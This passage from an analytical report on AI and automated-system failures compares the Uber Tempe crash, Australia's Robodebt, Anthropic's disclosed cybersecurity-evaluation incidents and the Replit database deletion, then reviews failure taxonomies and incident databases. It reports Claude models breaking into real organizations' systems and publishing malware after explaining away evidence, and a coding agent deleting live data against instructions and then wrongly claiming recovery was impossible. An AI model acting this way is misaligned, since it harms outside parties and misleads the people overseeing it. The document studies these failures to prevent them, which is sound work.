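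Putting the operator first among the causes is debatable. The NTSB writes that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, yet Uber's design depended on one person to do it. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. On the other hand, complacency is a better explanation for a wandering gaze than for streaming a television show, and company policy banned phones. Both the operator and Uber could have prevented the death, but only Uber could have changed the conditions for every car in the fleet.

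Uber had little warning from its earlier trips on this route, which its cars had driven about 50,000 times. Even if conditions had been identical on every trip, 50,000 trips without a death would be compatible with a true rate of about one death in 17,000 trips, by the 3/n rule.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, to consider that pedestrians might jaywalk, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The faults were therefore fixable, though engineers ran this test on a case they already knew.

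### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler model. The scheme tried to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned more than they reported. According to Mortgage Business, it ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023.

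People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office held only annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme combined the two. A program divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they didn't prove it, the agency demanded repayment.

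Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then stops work to study and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, she can earn A$400 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents. She correctly reports that she earns nothing while studying.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
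|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | Not claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$200 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$300 |

The program calculates a debt of 13 × A$300 = A$3,900, but she owes nothing. The annual income figure is correct to the dollar. The error is entirely in when she earned the money, which the annual figure doesn't show because many earning patterns add up to the same total.

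Deanna Amato's 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. She had a similar history, working full-time for the first six months of the financial year and then claiming a student benefit. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed departmental data for the Royal Commission, quotes her evidence in The Conversation.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Whiteford found that fewer than 3% of people with earnings on youth payments did so, along with about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5–10% of those on parenting payments. Among people whose income varied, more than 90% had periods when it differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight. The government had also spent years changing the benefit rules to encourage casual and part-time work, which made steady earnings less likely.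 So unlike Uber's software, which failed in an unusual situation, the averaging rule relied on an assumption that was false for most recipients with earnings.

Robodebt often demanded an exact sum that nobody had investigated, though the precision suggested someone had. The department had used averages before Robodebt. LSJ, a legal magazine, reports that the main legal objection was to using the annual average as the *only* basis for a debt. Robodebt reduced the human checking that might have found the actual fortnightly figures and relied on recipients to supply them.

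That moved the burden of proof from the agency to the recipients, as LSJ also notes. Some of the alleged overpayments dated back to 2010–11, so the agency could ask people for evidence of what they had earned in particular fortnights several years earlier. It treated a failure to provide proof as confirmation of the debt, but people may fail to reply because they have moved, lost their records or can't cope with the process. The scheme could correct only the mistakes that recipients could document, and a person who paid a false debt without complaint looked the same in its records as someone who owed the money.

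There was plenty of evidence that something was wrong, unlike in the cases the Epic sepsis program missed. In 2014 the Department of Social Services had legal advice that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The budget proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that the calculations were inaccurate and possibly unlawful. Whiteford recalled in the ANU Reporter that in 2017 he had warned about averaging and had thought officials could not possibly have done it.

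The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, paused it in January 2017 to fix problems. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme resumed. Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases, as the welfare law specialist Amy Schneider recounts in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process did not comply with the law. It later cancelled the debts, and the prime minister apologized in June 2020 (APRA, 2024).

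Part of the explanation is that people withheld information from those who could have acted on it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

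The tribunal decisions failed to change the scheme for a different reason. A person who won an appeal could have one debt cancelled, but the decision did not reach the people who controlled the model, so the rule that had produced the debt stayed in place. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agencies set up a system to bring significant decisions to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish more of its decisions.

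The Royal Commission blamed people and institutions far more than software. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists a rushed start, little interest in whether the scheme was legal, officials eager to deliver the savings ministers wanted, and dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis. It also says none of the institutions meant to check the government hindered the scheme.

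The Commission's 57 recommendations include documenting the assumptions behind such programs, giving frontline staff a way to report problems, and publishing the rules of automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Documenting assumptions resembles Leveson's advice to monitor the assumptions of a design. An assumption such as "earnings are the same every fortnight" is easy to test once somebody has written it down.

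Robodebt used division, not machine learning, and anyone who knew the rule could have checked a debt with a calculator. It is a useful comparison for AI systems because it shows that this kind of failure doesn't require an opaque or complicated program. Replacing the rule with a more capable AI model would not have solved the problem. The model might have guessed the likely pattern of someone's earnings more accurately, but it could not have worked out from the annual total what that person earned in a particular fortnight. Someone would still have had to obtain the payslips or decide not to raise the debt.

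The dishonesty also means that Robodebt only partly fits the pattern. The wrong model explains how the debts first arose, but not why the government kept raising them after the warnings.

### Claude in a simulation that was real

In the third case, the false information came from the testers. On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes these tests, in which an AI model has to break into another machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information.

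The instructions described Claude's surroundings as a simulation with no internet access. But the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look. When Claude came across real systems, it generally treated them as part of the exercise.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and identified three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. We can't calculate from this how often Claude attacks real systems when it has false information about its setting, because Anthropic doesn't report the number of runs in which the connection was open and Claude encountered a real system.

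The three AI models responded differently when they met evidence that their targets were real.

**Claude Opus 4.7** accounted for four of the six runs. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company and mistook it for the target. It obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real. In two, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. Recognizing that the system was real did not make it stop in any of the four runs.

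Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Early in the run, it reasoned correctly that this would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, and that it would be "NOT okay". But it then convinced itself that someone had staged the environment. It didn't recognize the organizations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the systems' date, in 2026, as proof of staging. It never reconsidered, even when real computers began to install the package, which it interpreted as a scripted part of the exercise. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not known about, and Claude went on to access more of that company's systems.

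**An internal research model** failed to reach its fictional target, then scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It too assumed that everything it found was simulated. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped the attack without prompting.

Mythos 5's mistake shows how a false belief can survive contrary evidence. Suppose an AI model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, which means odds of 99 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the probability of the evidence in a simulation divided by its probability in reality. In 2026, a real computer would show a 2026 date, and a realistic simulation probably would too, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds should hardly change. If the AI model treats the date as 50 times more likely in a simulation, perhaps because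 its training data come from earlier years, the odds rise to 4,950 to 1.

That can reverse the decision. In the earlier stakes calculation, where a mistake does 1,000 times as much harm as a success does good, an action is worth taking only if the odds of being right are better than 1,000 to 1. At 99 to 1 the AI model should hold back, but at 4,950 to 1 it would go ahead. These numbers are invented, since Mythos 5 didn't state any odds, but they show how one misread clue could change the decision.

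A belief in a simulation is also unusually hard to disprove from inside, because the AI model can reconcile almost anything it sees with that belief. Anthropic points out that such tests often include realistic details on purpose, so a target's realism is weak evidence that it is real. Still, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to create the accounts it needed with outside services, and it should have counted this as evidence. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized from this that the package would be public. Asking the testers could have settled the matter more reliably than any amount of reasoning about dates.

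Nothing outside the AI models corrected them in time either. The earliest incidents occurred in April, but Anthropic identified all three only on 24 July, the day after it began its review. It began the review because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that some of its own AI models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Anthropic published its account, it had made contact with two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

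Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and setup around the AI model. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the tests as they ran and reviewing the records more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also thinks clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The AI models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

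The operational explanation is partly convincing. Without an internet connection, none of this would have happened, whatever the AI models believed. But it explains less about Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that the target was real. Anthropic's overall analysis attributes this to the model's assumption that the real system was part of the challenge, but the more detailed account reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Even in those two, the false belief was that Claude had permission to attack the company, not that the company was fictional. Anthropic also criticizes how far Mythos 5 went, regardless of what it believed, and plans more training on this. Whether such behaviour counts as misalignment depends partly on the definition, which a later section discusses.

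Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped, which is consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It rightly adds that the three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different exercise and encountered different evidence, and the research model's clue may have been clearer.

Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The review would include access to all the transcripts. Anthropic still described it as planned in a later post. The original account lists one correction, dated 3 August, which concerns the name of the evaluation in OpenAI's incident and doesn't affect the findings about Claude.

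### A coding agent deletes a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database after he told it to make no further changes. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted live data and said that this should never have been possible.

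Lemkin posted the agent's explanation, which was that it had panicked after seeing empty results from the database. If that is right, the agent mistook an empty result for a fault it had to repair. But a language model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible story that has little to do with the actual cause, and "panicked" is a word people use when they explain their mistakes. The explanation is therefore weak evidence of what the agent assumed when it ran the command.

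The agent's overconfidence is better documented. It made a change that looked irreversible without asking Lemkin, although he was available and had told it to ask. Afterwards it told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed this second false statement about the same system, he might have lost the data for good.

Masad's response concentrated on the setup around the agent. Replit began to separate the databases that developers use for testing from the live ones, and said it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. This was a sensible response, because Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction and the agent could still delete live data. Carey had argued that a shutdown mechanism should work even when the rest of the design is wrong, and the same reasoning applies to a ban on changes.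 An agent with no access to the live database can't damage the data in it, even if its picture of the situation is completely wrong.

The separation would reduce the damage from the agent's mistake without correcting it. The agent might still delete a test database for the same bad reason, but the developer could then learn from the failure without losing much.

### The four cases compared

None of the cases meets all four conditions without some qualification:

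| Case | High stakes | Approximate model | Overstated precision | No timely corrective feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | Present: a pedestrian died | Present: no jaywalking goal, and past positions lost | Disputed: no stated confidence, but the car kept its speed | Present: the operator was looking away and the alert came too late |
| Robodebt | Present: false debts for a very large number of people | Present: annual income spread evenly | Present: exact debts without evidence for each fortnight | Disputed: warnings came in time, but officials withheld or overrode them |
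| Claude incidents | Present: access to three real organizations | Present at first; disputed for Opus 4.7 after it recognized the real target | Present for Mythos 5; less clear for the other two | Mostly present; the research model corrected itself after breaking in |
| Database deletion | Partly absent: the owner restored the data | Probable, but the evidence is the agent's own account | Present: the agent wrongly ruled out a recovery | Partly absent: too late to stop the deletion, but in time to reverse the loss |

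The cases differ most in the fourth column. In Tempe, useful information reached the sensors, but the software discarded it. In Robodebt, it reached the government, but people kept it from those who could act on it. Mythos 5's written reasoning contained the evidence but gave reasons to discount it. Another sensor or warning alone would have done little in these three cases.

The cases compared here became known because they went badly wrong. Investigators work backwards from the outcome, so the important clue stands out in a way it could not have at the time. The system's changing classification of Herzberg looks like an obvious warning in a table that contains nothing else. An engineer deciding whether the car should slow down at every such change would have needed to know how often classifications changed without any danger, and how many rear-end collisions the extra braking might cause.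 After the crash, Uber removed the braking delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before.

Some of the evidence also comes from organizations with an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic searched its own records, decided which runs counted as incidents and wrote the explanation of their causes. It published embarrassing details, which gives some reason to believe its account, but a company can describe events candidly and still favour the explanation with the easiest fix. Replit had a commercial reason to present the deletion as a problem with a ready solution. Even the NTSB's independent investigation relied partly on simulations by Volvo and Uber.

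Robodebt shows that outside investigators need reliable access to information as well as independence. The Ombudsman was independent and investigated the scheme in 2017, but reached a reassuring conclusion after an official had misled the investigation. The Royal Commission recommended that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman have a stronger power to obtain information from them. Outside reviewers of an AI company need similar access, because if they see only the records the company selects, they may check its explanation against the same evidence the company used to form it.

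## Classification schemes and incident databases

The four cases above fit in one small table because someone had already described each in detail. To learn from hundreds of failures, people need categories they can apply more quickly. They use these categories to choose a response to a failure, find causes that recur in different systems, and count failures of each kind.

A classification scheme that helps an engineer choose a response to a failure may not help a researcher count failures. The engineer needs categories that separate failures with different remedies, even if some categories contain only one case. The researcher needs categories that different people apply in the same way, and a collection of cases without large unknown gaps.

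### Consequences, agency, preventability and stage

Scott and Yampolskiy hoped that their scheme would make it simpler to choose a response. It has four dimensions:

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Consequences | Physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, for individuals, corporations or communities |
| Agency | Accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious |
| Preventability | Trivial, with some difficulty, with great difficulty, or unpreventable |
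| Stage at which the fault entered | Concept, design, development, testing, operation or decommissioning |

One classification scheme gives the same codes to Uber's crash in Tempe and to an accident in which an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a container of bear spray: physical harm to an individual, negligent, preventable with some difficulty, and introduced at testing. The category of physical harm runs from inconvenience to death, so the codes don't show which accident was worse. They also can't be used to choose a response. Uber had to change how its software predicted people's movements, while a warehouse could store pressurized containers where robots can't reach them.

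The Uber codes also depend on an early account of the crash. Scott and Yampolskiy cite a May 2018 news report and attribute the crash to software that dismissed the pedestrian as a false alarm. The NTSB's later account of how the software predicted her movements points to a fault introduced during design, although she was killed during testing.

Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge that judgments of agency and preventability are unavoidably subjective. For example, they code as accidental, and preventable only with great difficulty, a fatal Tesla crash in which the car had asked its driver to take over. An analyst who thinks drivers predictably miss such requests would code it as negligent.

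None of the four dimensions covers what the system assumed, how certain its output appeared, or whether anyone received a warning. Suppose Uber's software had predicted the collision and alerted the operator five seconds beforehand, but she had ignored the alert. The codes could stay the same, although the main problem would be the operator's attention instead of the software's predictions. Scott and Yampolskiy leave recommending responses for their categories to later work.

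### Where the fault lies

Scott and Yampolskiy also reprint a 1994 list by the computer scientist Peter Neumann that sorts computer failures by source. Its ten entries include omissions in the requirements, design flaws, programming bugs, hardware malfunctions, mistakes in use, deliberate misuse, natural causes and faulty upgrades. Scott and Yampolskiy consider it too broad in some respects and too narrow in others, and they leave hardware out of their own scheme.

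Neumann's list is better at separating the false alarms described at the start. The chip that failed in 1980 counts as a hardware malfunction, and the failure to account for the moon at Thule counts as an omission in the requirements. But someone could also file the Thule alarm under natural causes, which would wrongly suggest that the designers could not have prevented it.

*Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) sorts 28 causes of failure into six groups. It divides them by whether they affect a system's input, processing or output, and by whether someone failed to do something necessary (an omission) or did something they should not have done (a commission). Several of the causes, including obsolete training data, feedback loops that worsen a bias, and a system with no way to consult a human, match parts of the pattern this report describes.

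Their analysis of a minor collision in Las Vegas shows how a scheme can influence the choice of remedy. A driverless shuttle bus stopped for a delivery truck that was reversing across its path, but it stopped too close and didn't sound its horn, and the truck scraped it. The truck driver had seen the bus and then looked away to watch a pedestrian, because he assumed that the bus would leave enough room. "I figured the thing was in control," he told investigators. An operator was on board the bus, but company policy was to keep the manual controller locked in a storage compartment during rides.

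Chanda and Banerjee classify this as an omission in the input, because the developers had not prepared the system for a reversing truck. They recommend using AI to search traffic-camera footage for unusual situations that developers could use in training. This might well help with reversing trucks, but keeping the controller within the operator's reach would have been cheaper and would also help in situations that no camera has recorded.

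Chanda and Banerjee's method makes it easy to miss that remedy. Analysts must rule out errors in the input before they consider processing, and rule out both before they consider output. In hindsight, they can describe almost any failure as a situation missing from the input, so the analysis may stop at that first stage. Chanda and Banerjee acknowledge that their categories are not airtight and that a failure can have several causes.

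Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, object that debates about the ethics of AI often assume that the systems work. They started with more than 800 cases in a crowdsourced repository and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology claimed to use AI or data and its failure had caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- **Impossible tasks**, which no system could do with the available data
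- **Engineering failures**, such as design mistakes and missing safety features
- **Failures after deployment**, caused by unfamiliar conditions, attacks or unexpected interactions
- **Communication failures**, in which someone falsifies, overstates or misrepresents what a system can do

One of their examples, Michigan's MIDAS program, resembles Robodebt. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. One man, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

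The category of impossible tasks is useful because even skilled developers should abandon such tasks. Raji and colleagues warn that claims of impossibility sometimes rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, but Robodebt's task was impossible for a simpler, arithmetical reason.

Communication failures resemble overstated precision, but they concern claims about a product as a whole. A vendor might accurately advertise that its program is right 80% of the time, while the program presents every answer with the same confidence. Users would then know how often to expect mistakes, but not which answers to check.

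### Whether people can intervene

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, classify systems before they fail. They start from normal accident theory. Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. Other researchers replied that some organizations avoid major accidents for long periods through training, redundancy and letting the people on the spot make decisions. Both views can be right if a system is retired before its inevitable accident happens.

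Williams and Yampolskiy score a system's coupling and complexity, and add four measures of whether people could intervene in time: the delay between an output and its effect, how observable the system's internal state is, how often the system receives human attention, and how easily an operator could correct a malfunction. Based on these scores, they recommend that the owner add monitoring if the delay is very short and either observability or attention is poor. If a malfunction is hard to correct and the system can't be switched off, they recommend that the owner maintain a backup that doesn't use AI.

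Of the schemes discussed here, theirs comes closest to covering corrective feedback, but it omits stated precision. The cold room with the misplaced pallet would score well on all four measures because the vaccine takes hours to spoil, anyone can understand the controller, staff look at the display every day, and moving the pallet is easy. The vaccine would still spoil, because the display shows 4.0 °C and gives nobody a reason to look further.

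A risk assessment can also leave out an important kind of harm. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a Roomba, a small robot vacuum cleaner, could do at most about $200 of damage by moving around a home. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that had got caught in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor. Paramedics had to help free the person.

### Learning from records of agents

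AI agents can leave detailed records of their actions, so researchers can study them without relying on news reports. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, examined 142 failed attempts by three OpenAI models, with a total of 3,656 turns of interaction between an agent and its tools. The tasks involved airline bookings, retail orders, computer files, customer records and medical records. For each attempt, they found the first step that went wrong and assigned it to one of six kinds of failure. They ignored mistakes that the agent corrected itself and that didn't affect the result.

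They then changed the tools but not the AI models. The table adds up GPT-4.1's failures on 150 tasks before and after the changes:

| What went wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't find all the information it needed | 13 | 2 |
| The agent was wrong about its current location in the system | 3 | 1 |
| The agent misused information it had found | 14 | 6 |
| The agent broke a rule or wrongly thought that a rule applied | 4 | 4 |
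| The agent didn't follow the user's instructions | 7 | 11 |
| The agent used up its allowance of turns or text | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 53 | 32 |

The first two kinds are closest to the pattern. On the medical tasks, one tool returned only part of a patient's record by default. The agents often didn't realize this and carried on as if they had the whole record. For each of the three AI models, at least 90% of failures on these tasks came from not finding the necessary information. On the file tasks, agents sometimes lost track of which folder they were in and ran commands in the wrong one.

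The fixes for these two kinds were simple. The medical tool now reported how many records existed and how many the agent had received, and the file tool confirmed the new folder after every move. Other changes made tools sort lists, check rules or combine steps that agents usually took together. On the 30 medical tasks, GPT-4.1's failures to find information fell from ten to none. But because the agent now read much more of each patient's record, it used up its allowance on four tasks, which had not happened before.

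Failures to follow instructions also rose, from 7 to 11, because some agents now got far enough to make that mistake. When researchers record only the first failure in each attempt, they can't see how many others would have followed, so eliminating the most common kind may reduce failed attempts by less than its share of the recorded failures.

The table covers the tasks that Song and colleagues used to design the changes, so it may exaggerate the benefit. Across all three AI models, success rates rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points on those tasks and 7.0 points on tasks set aside for evaluation. The 7.0-point gain is good evidence that the changes helped. It doesn't show that the classification was necessary, because nobody compared these changes with ones engineers had chosen without it.

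*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in systems where several language-model agents share a task. Its scheme, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Across 1,642 records from seven such systems, flaws in the system's design accounted for 44.2% of failures, breakdowns in coordination between agents ("inter-agent misalignment") for 32.3%, and poor checking of the result for 23.5%.

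*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) connects the three categories with three places to add outside checks: the instructions given to each agent, the handovers between agents, and the criteria for deciding that the task is complete. This is a sensible way to turn the categories into remedies. The paper also warns, like Leveson, that checking every component separately can't replace checking the whole system. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues instead that someone who knows only a system's design can't use MAST to predict which of the 14 failures it is most likely to have.

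### Whether coders agree

If two people would put the same failure in different categories, a count depends on who did the coding. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters most for rare failures. Suppose two coders each mark a failure as present in 5% of records. If they chose the records at random, they would agree on 90.5% of them, mostly by both marking it absent. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only about 0.47.

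Cemri and colleagues' coders reached high agreement, 0.88, but on only 15 records. A failure that occurs in 5% of records would on average appear in fewer than one of those 15. A language model then labelled the full collection, and its agreement with human coders was 0.77. When the researchers applied the scheme to systems they had not used to develop it, agreement was 0.79.

Agreement can be much lower when coders have to judge whether an agent had a basis for what it said. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), in which agents solve puzzles together, four experts reached a kappa of only 0.398 on this question. Failures in this category included stating counts without confirming them and assuming without checking that a mapping was correct. Agreement may have been low because agents don't always write down their assumptions, so coders have to guess. If so, failures caused by a wrong assumption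 would be hard to count even with complete records.

Using language models to identify the causes of failures doesn't solve the problem. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, gave several models the same final answers, correct answers and definitions of failure, but the models still identified different causes. Their results might have been more consistent if they had also been given a record of how the agents reached their answers.

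Coders sometimes disagree because a failure has more than one cause and they pick different ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore allows several labels for each failure. It also warns that developers could misuse its scheme by adding superficial monitoring to make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

### One Claude incident under three schemes

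Claude Mythos 5's publication of a malicious software package during a security test shows how much the choice of scheme can matter. The classifications below apply each scheme's definitions to Anthropic's account of the incident:

| Scheme | Classification | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Scott and Yampolskiy | Financial harm to corporations; negligent; preventable with some difficulty; introduced at testing | Check the test environment's connections before each test |
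| Song and colleagues | Wrong about its current location | Have the environment report whether it is connected to the internet |
| Williams and Yampolskiy | Effects within an hour; readable reasoning; no timely human attention; easy to stop but hard to undo | Monitor tests as they run |

Scott and Yampolskiy's scheme has no category for unauthorized access to a company's systems. The closest is financial harm, which they used for a case in which someone hacked rental scooters. The remedy comes from the codes for negligence and testing, which point to the people who set up the test and left open a connection they believed was closed.

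In Song and colleagues' terms, Mythos 5 made the same kind of mistake as an agent that runs a command in the wrong folder. Their remedy worked for folders because the agents had no reason to doubt the tool's output. Mythos 5 had already dismissed several genuine signs as staged, so it might have dismissed an accurate message too. The environment would also have had to detect the connection itself, since the people who wrote the instructions didn't know about it.

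Williams and Yampolskiy's measures point to monitoring because the package did its damage within about an hour and Anthropic noticed only in a later review. Monitoring wouldn't require anyone to know in advance that the connection was open, or Mythos 5 to believe a message about it. But someone would have to read the agent's reasoning and stop the test within minutes.

The three remedies are compatible, and Anthropic proposed the first and third. An analyst using only one of these schemes might have stopped after finding one remedy.

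### How incident databases collect cases

Most failures don't get an investigation like Anthropic's or the NTSB's, so researchers rely on databases of published reports. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) describes the AI Incident Database, which covers cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused real-world harm. People submit links to articles in the general, trade and academic press, and the database groups all reports of the same event under one number. For example, the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 are one incident, with 18 reports when the paper was written.

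The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which also draws on news reports but uses software to find and classify them. The software can search far more articles than volunteers, but it misses incidents that no outlet reported.

McGregor intended the AI Incident Database to help people find out what can go wrong before they release a product. Someone planning an automatic translation feature could search for "translate" and find the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The database doesn't need to be complete for this purpose, because one well-described case is enough to reveal a danger the developers had overlooked.

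News reports rarely explain the technical cause of a failure. Pittaras and McGregor propose a way to infer it in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. An expert first identifies the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always known. The expert then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, together with technical knowledge, to infer how the system worked and why it failed. The expert marks each label as either "known" or "potential".

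When Pittaras and McGregor reported their first results in early 2023, experts had labelled 41 incidents, with an average of 3.78 causes each. About 51% of all the labels were only "potential". Showing this uncertainty is a strength of the scheme, but any count of causes that doesn't separate the "potential" labels from the rest will include many educated guesses.

Earlier labels may also influence later ones. If the first expert to label a translation incident mistakenly blames limited training data, later experts will see that label on similar cases and may repeat it. After twenty incidents labeled this way, limited training data would look like a well-established cause. This resembles the feedback loop in predictive policing.

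The technical focus can also hide other remedies. Pittaras and McGregor attribute the Facebook case to biased and limited training data, which suggests collecting better data. In his earlier paper, McGregor wrote that no technology could then prevent such mistakes and suggested clearly labeling the text as a machine translation. The label would not correct the translation but would present it as less precise, and a police officer might then ask an Arabic speaker to read the original.

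### Why the counts are not failure rates

The AI Incident Database contained 92 incidents when Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed it in 2021. Pittaras and McGregor's 41 incidents made up 12.4% of the database in early 2023, which implies a total of about 330. People were using more AI systems by then, journalists may have become more interested in them, and volunteers may have added older cases, so the increase doesn't show that AI failures became more than three times as common.

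The totals also depend on what each collection includes. The repository that Raji and colleagues used includes controversies and already had more than 800 cases when they published in 2022. They kept only about a third of those cases.

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of uses, and the databases provide neither. Suppose system A fails 10 times in 1,000 uses, and the press reports eight of those failures because they are dramatic. System B fails 1,000 times in 10,000 uses, but the press reports only five. A database would list eight incidents for A and five for B, although B fails ten times as often per use. McGregor acknowledges that incidents with more reports tend to be more damaging, more sensational, or both.

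The same selection affects comparisons between causes. Williams and Yampolskiy found some degree of malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 incidents and concluded that fewer than 10% of AI incidents are malicious if these are representative. They may not be, because journalists might be more likely to report an attack than an ordinary malfunction, and attackers might be better at keeping their actions secret. Nobody can tell from the database which effect is larger.

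Silent failures create the largest gap. In *MAESTRO*, about 75% of the failures produced no error message, only a plausible answer that proved unusable when someone inspected it. That share comes from tests and may differ in everyday use, but journalists are unlikely to hear about failures that users don't notice. The Claude incidents became public only because Anthropic searched its own records. Without the researchers' study, databases would have had nothing to collect about the sepsis cases that Epic's program missed, and even with it those cases might count as a single incident.

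McGregor reports that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry investigates and records its accidents. Calculating that figure requires a record of passenger miles as well as deaths. Aviation databases also include events that only raised the risk of an accident, such as a cockpit fire the crew quickly put out. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses too, but the press has less reason to report them. Pittaras and McGregor wrote in 2023 that AI developers had no comparable duty to report incidents.

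McGregor designed the database so that any organization can add its own classification without the others' agreement. Someone could add fields for what a system assumed, how certain its output appeared, and who received evidence against it and when. Analysts could fill in most of these for the Tempe crash from the NTSB's report, but for an incident known only from a few news articles, they would have to mark most of them "unknown".

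## Whether more capable systems will fail this way less often

The systems described so far range from a rule that divides by 26 to AI models that can break into a company's computers, so capability alone doesn't prevent this kind of failure. More capable systems might still fail this way less often, because they can build a better model of the situation and find more ways to check it. But people also give them harder tasks with less supervision, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

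### Reasons to expect mistakes to continue

The essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025) argues that even a system far more capable than any person would get things wrong. It gives three reasons: systems learn skills by failing at them, there is always a harder task to attempt, and judging the limits of one's own ability is itself difficult.

Learning from failure is dangerous only when the failures do harm. A program can lose a million practice games before it plays one that matters, and skills often carry over between tasks. But practice can leave out something important, as Smith said of simulated worlds, and then the system can't learn about it until it is in real use.

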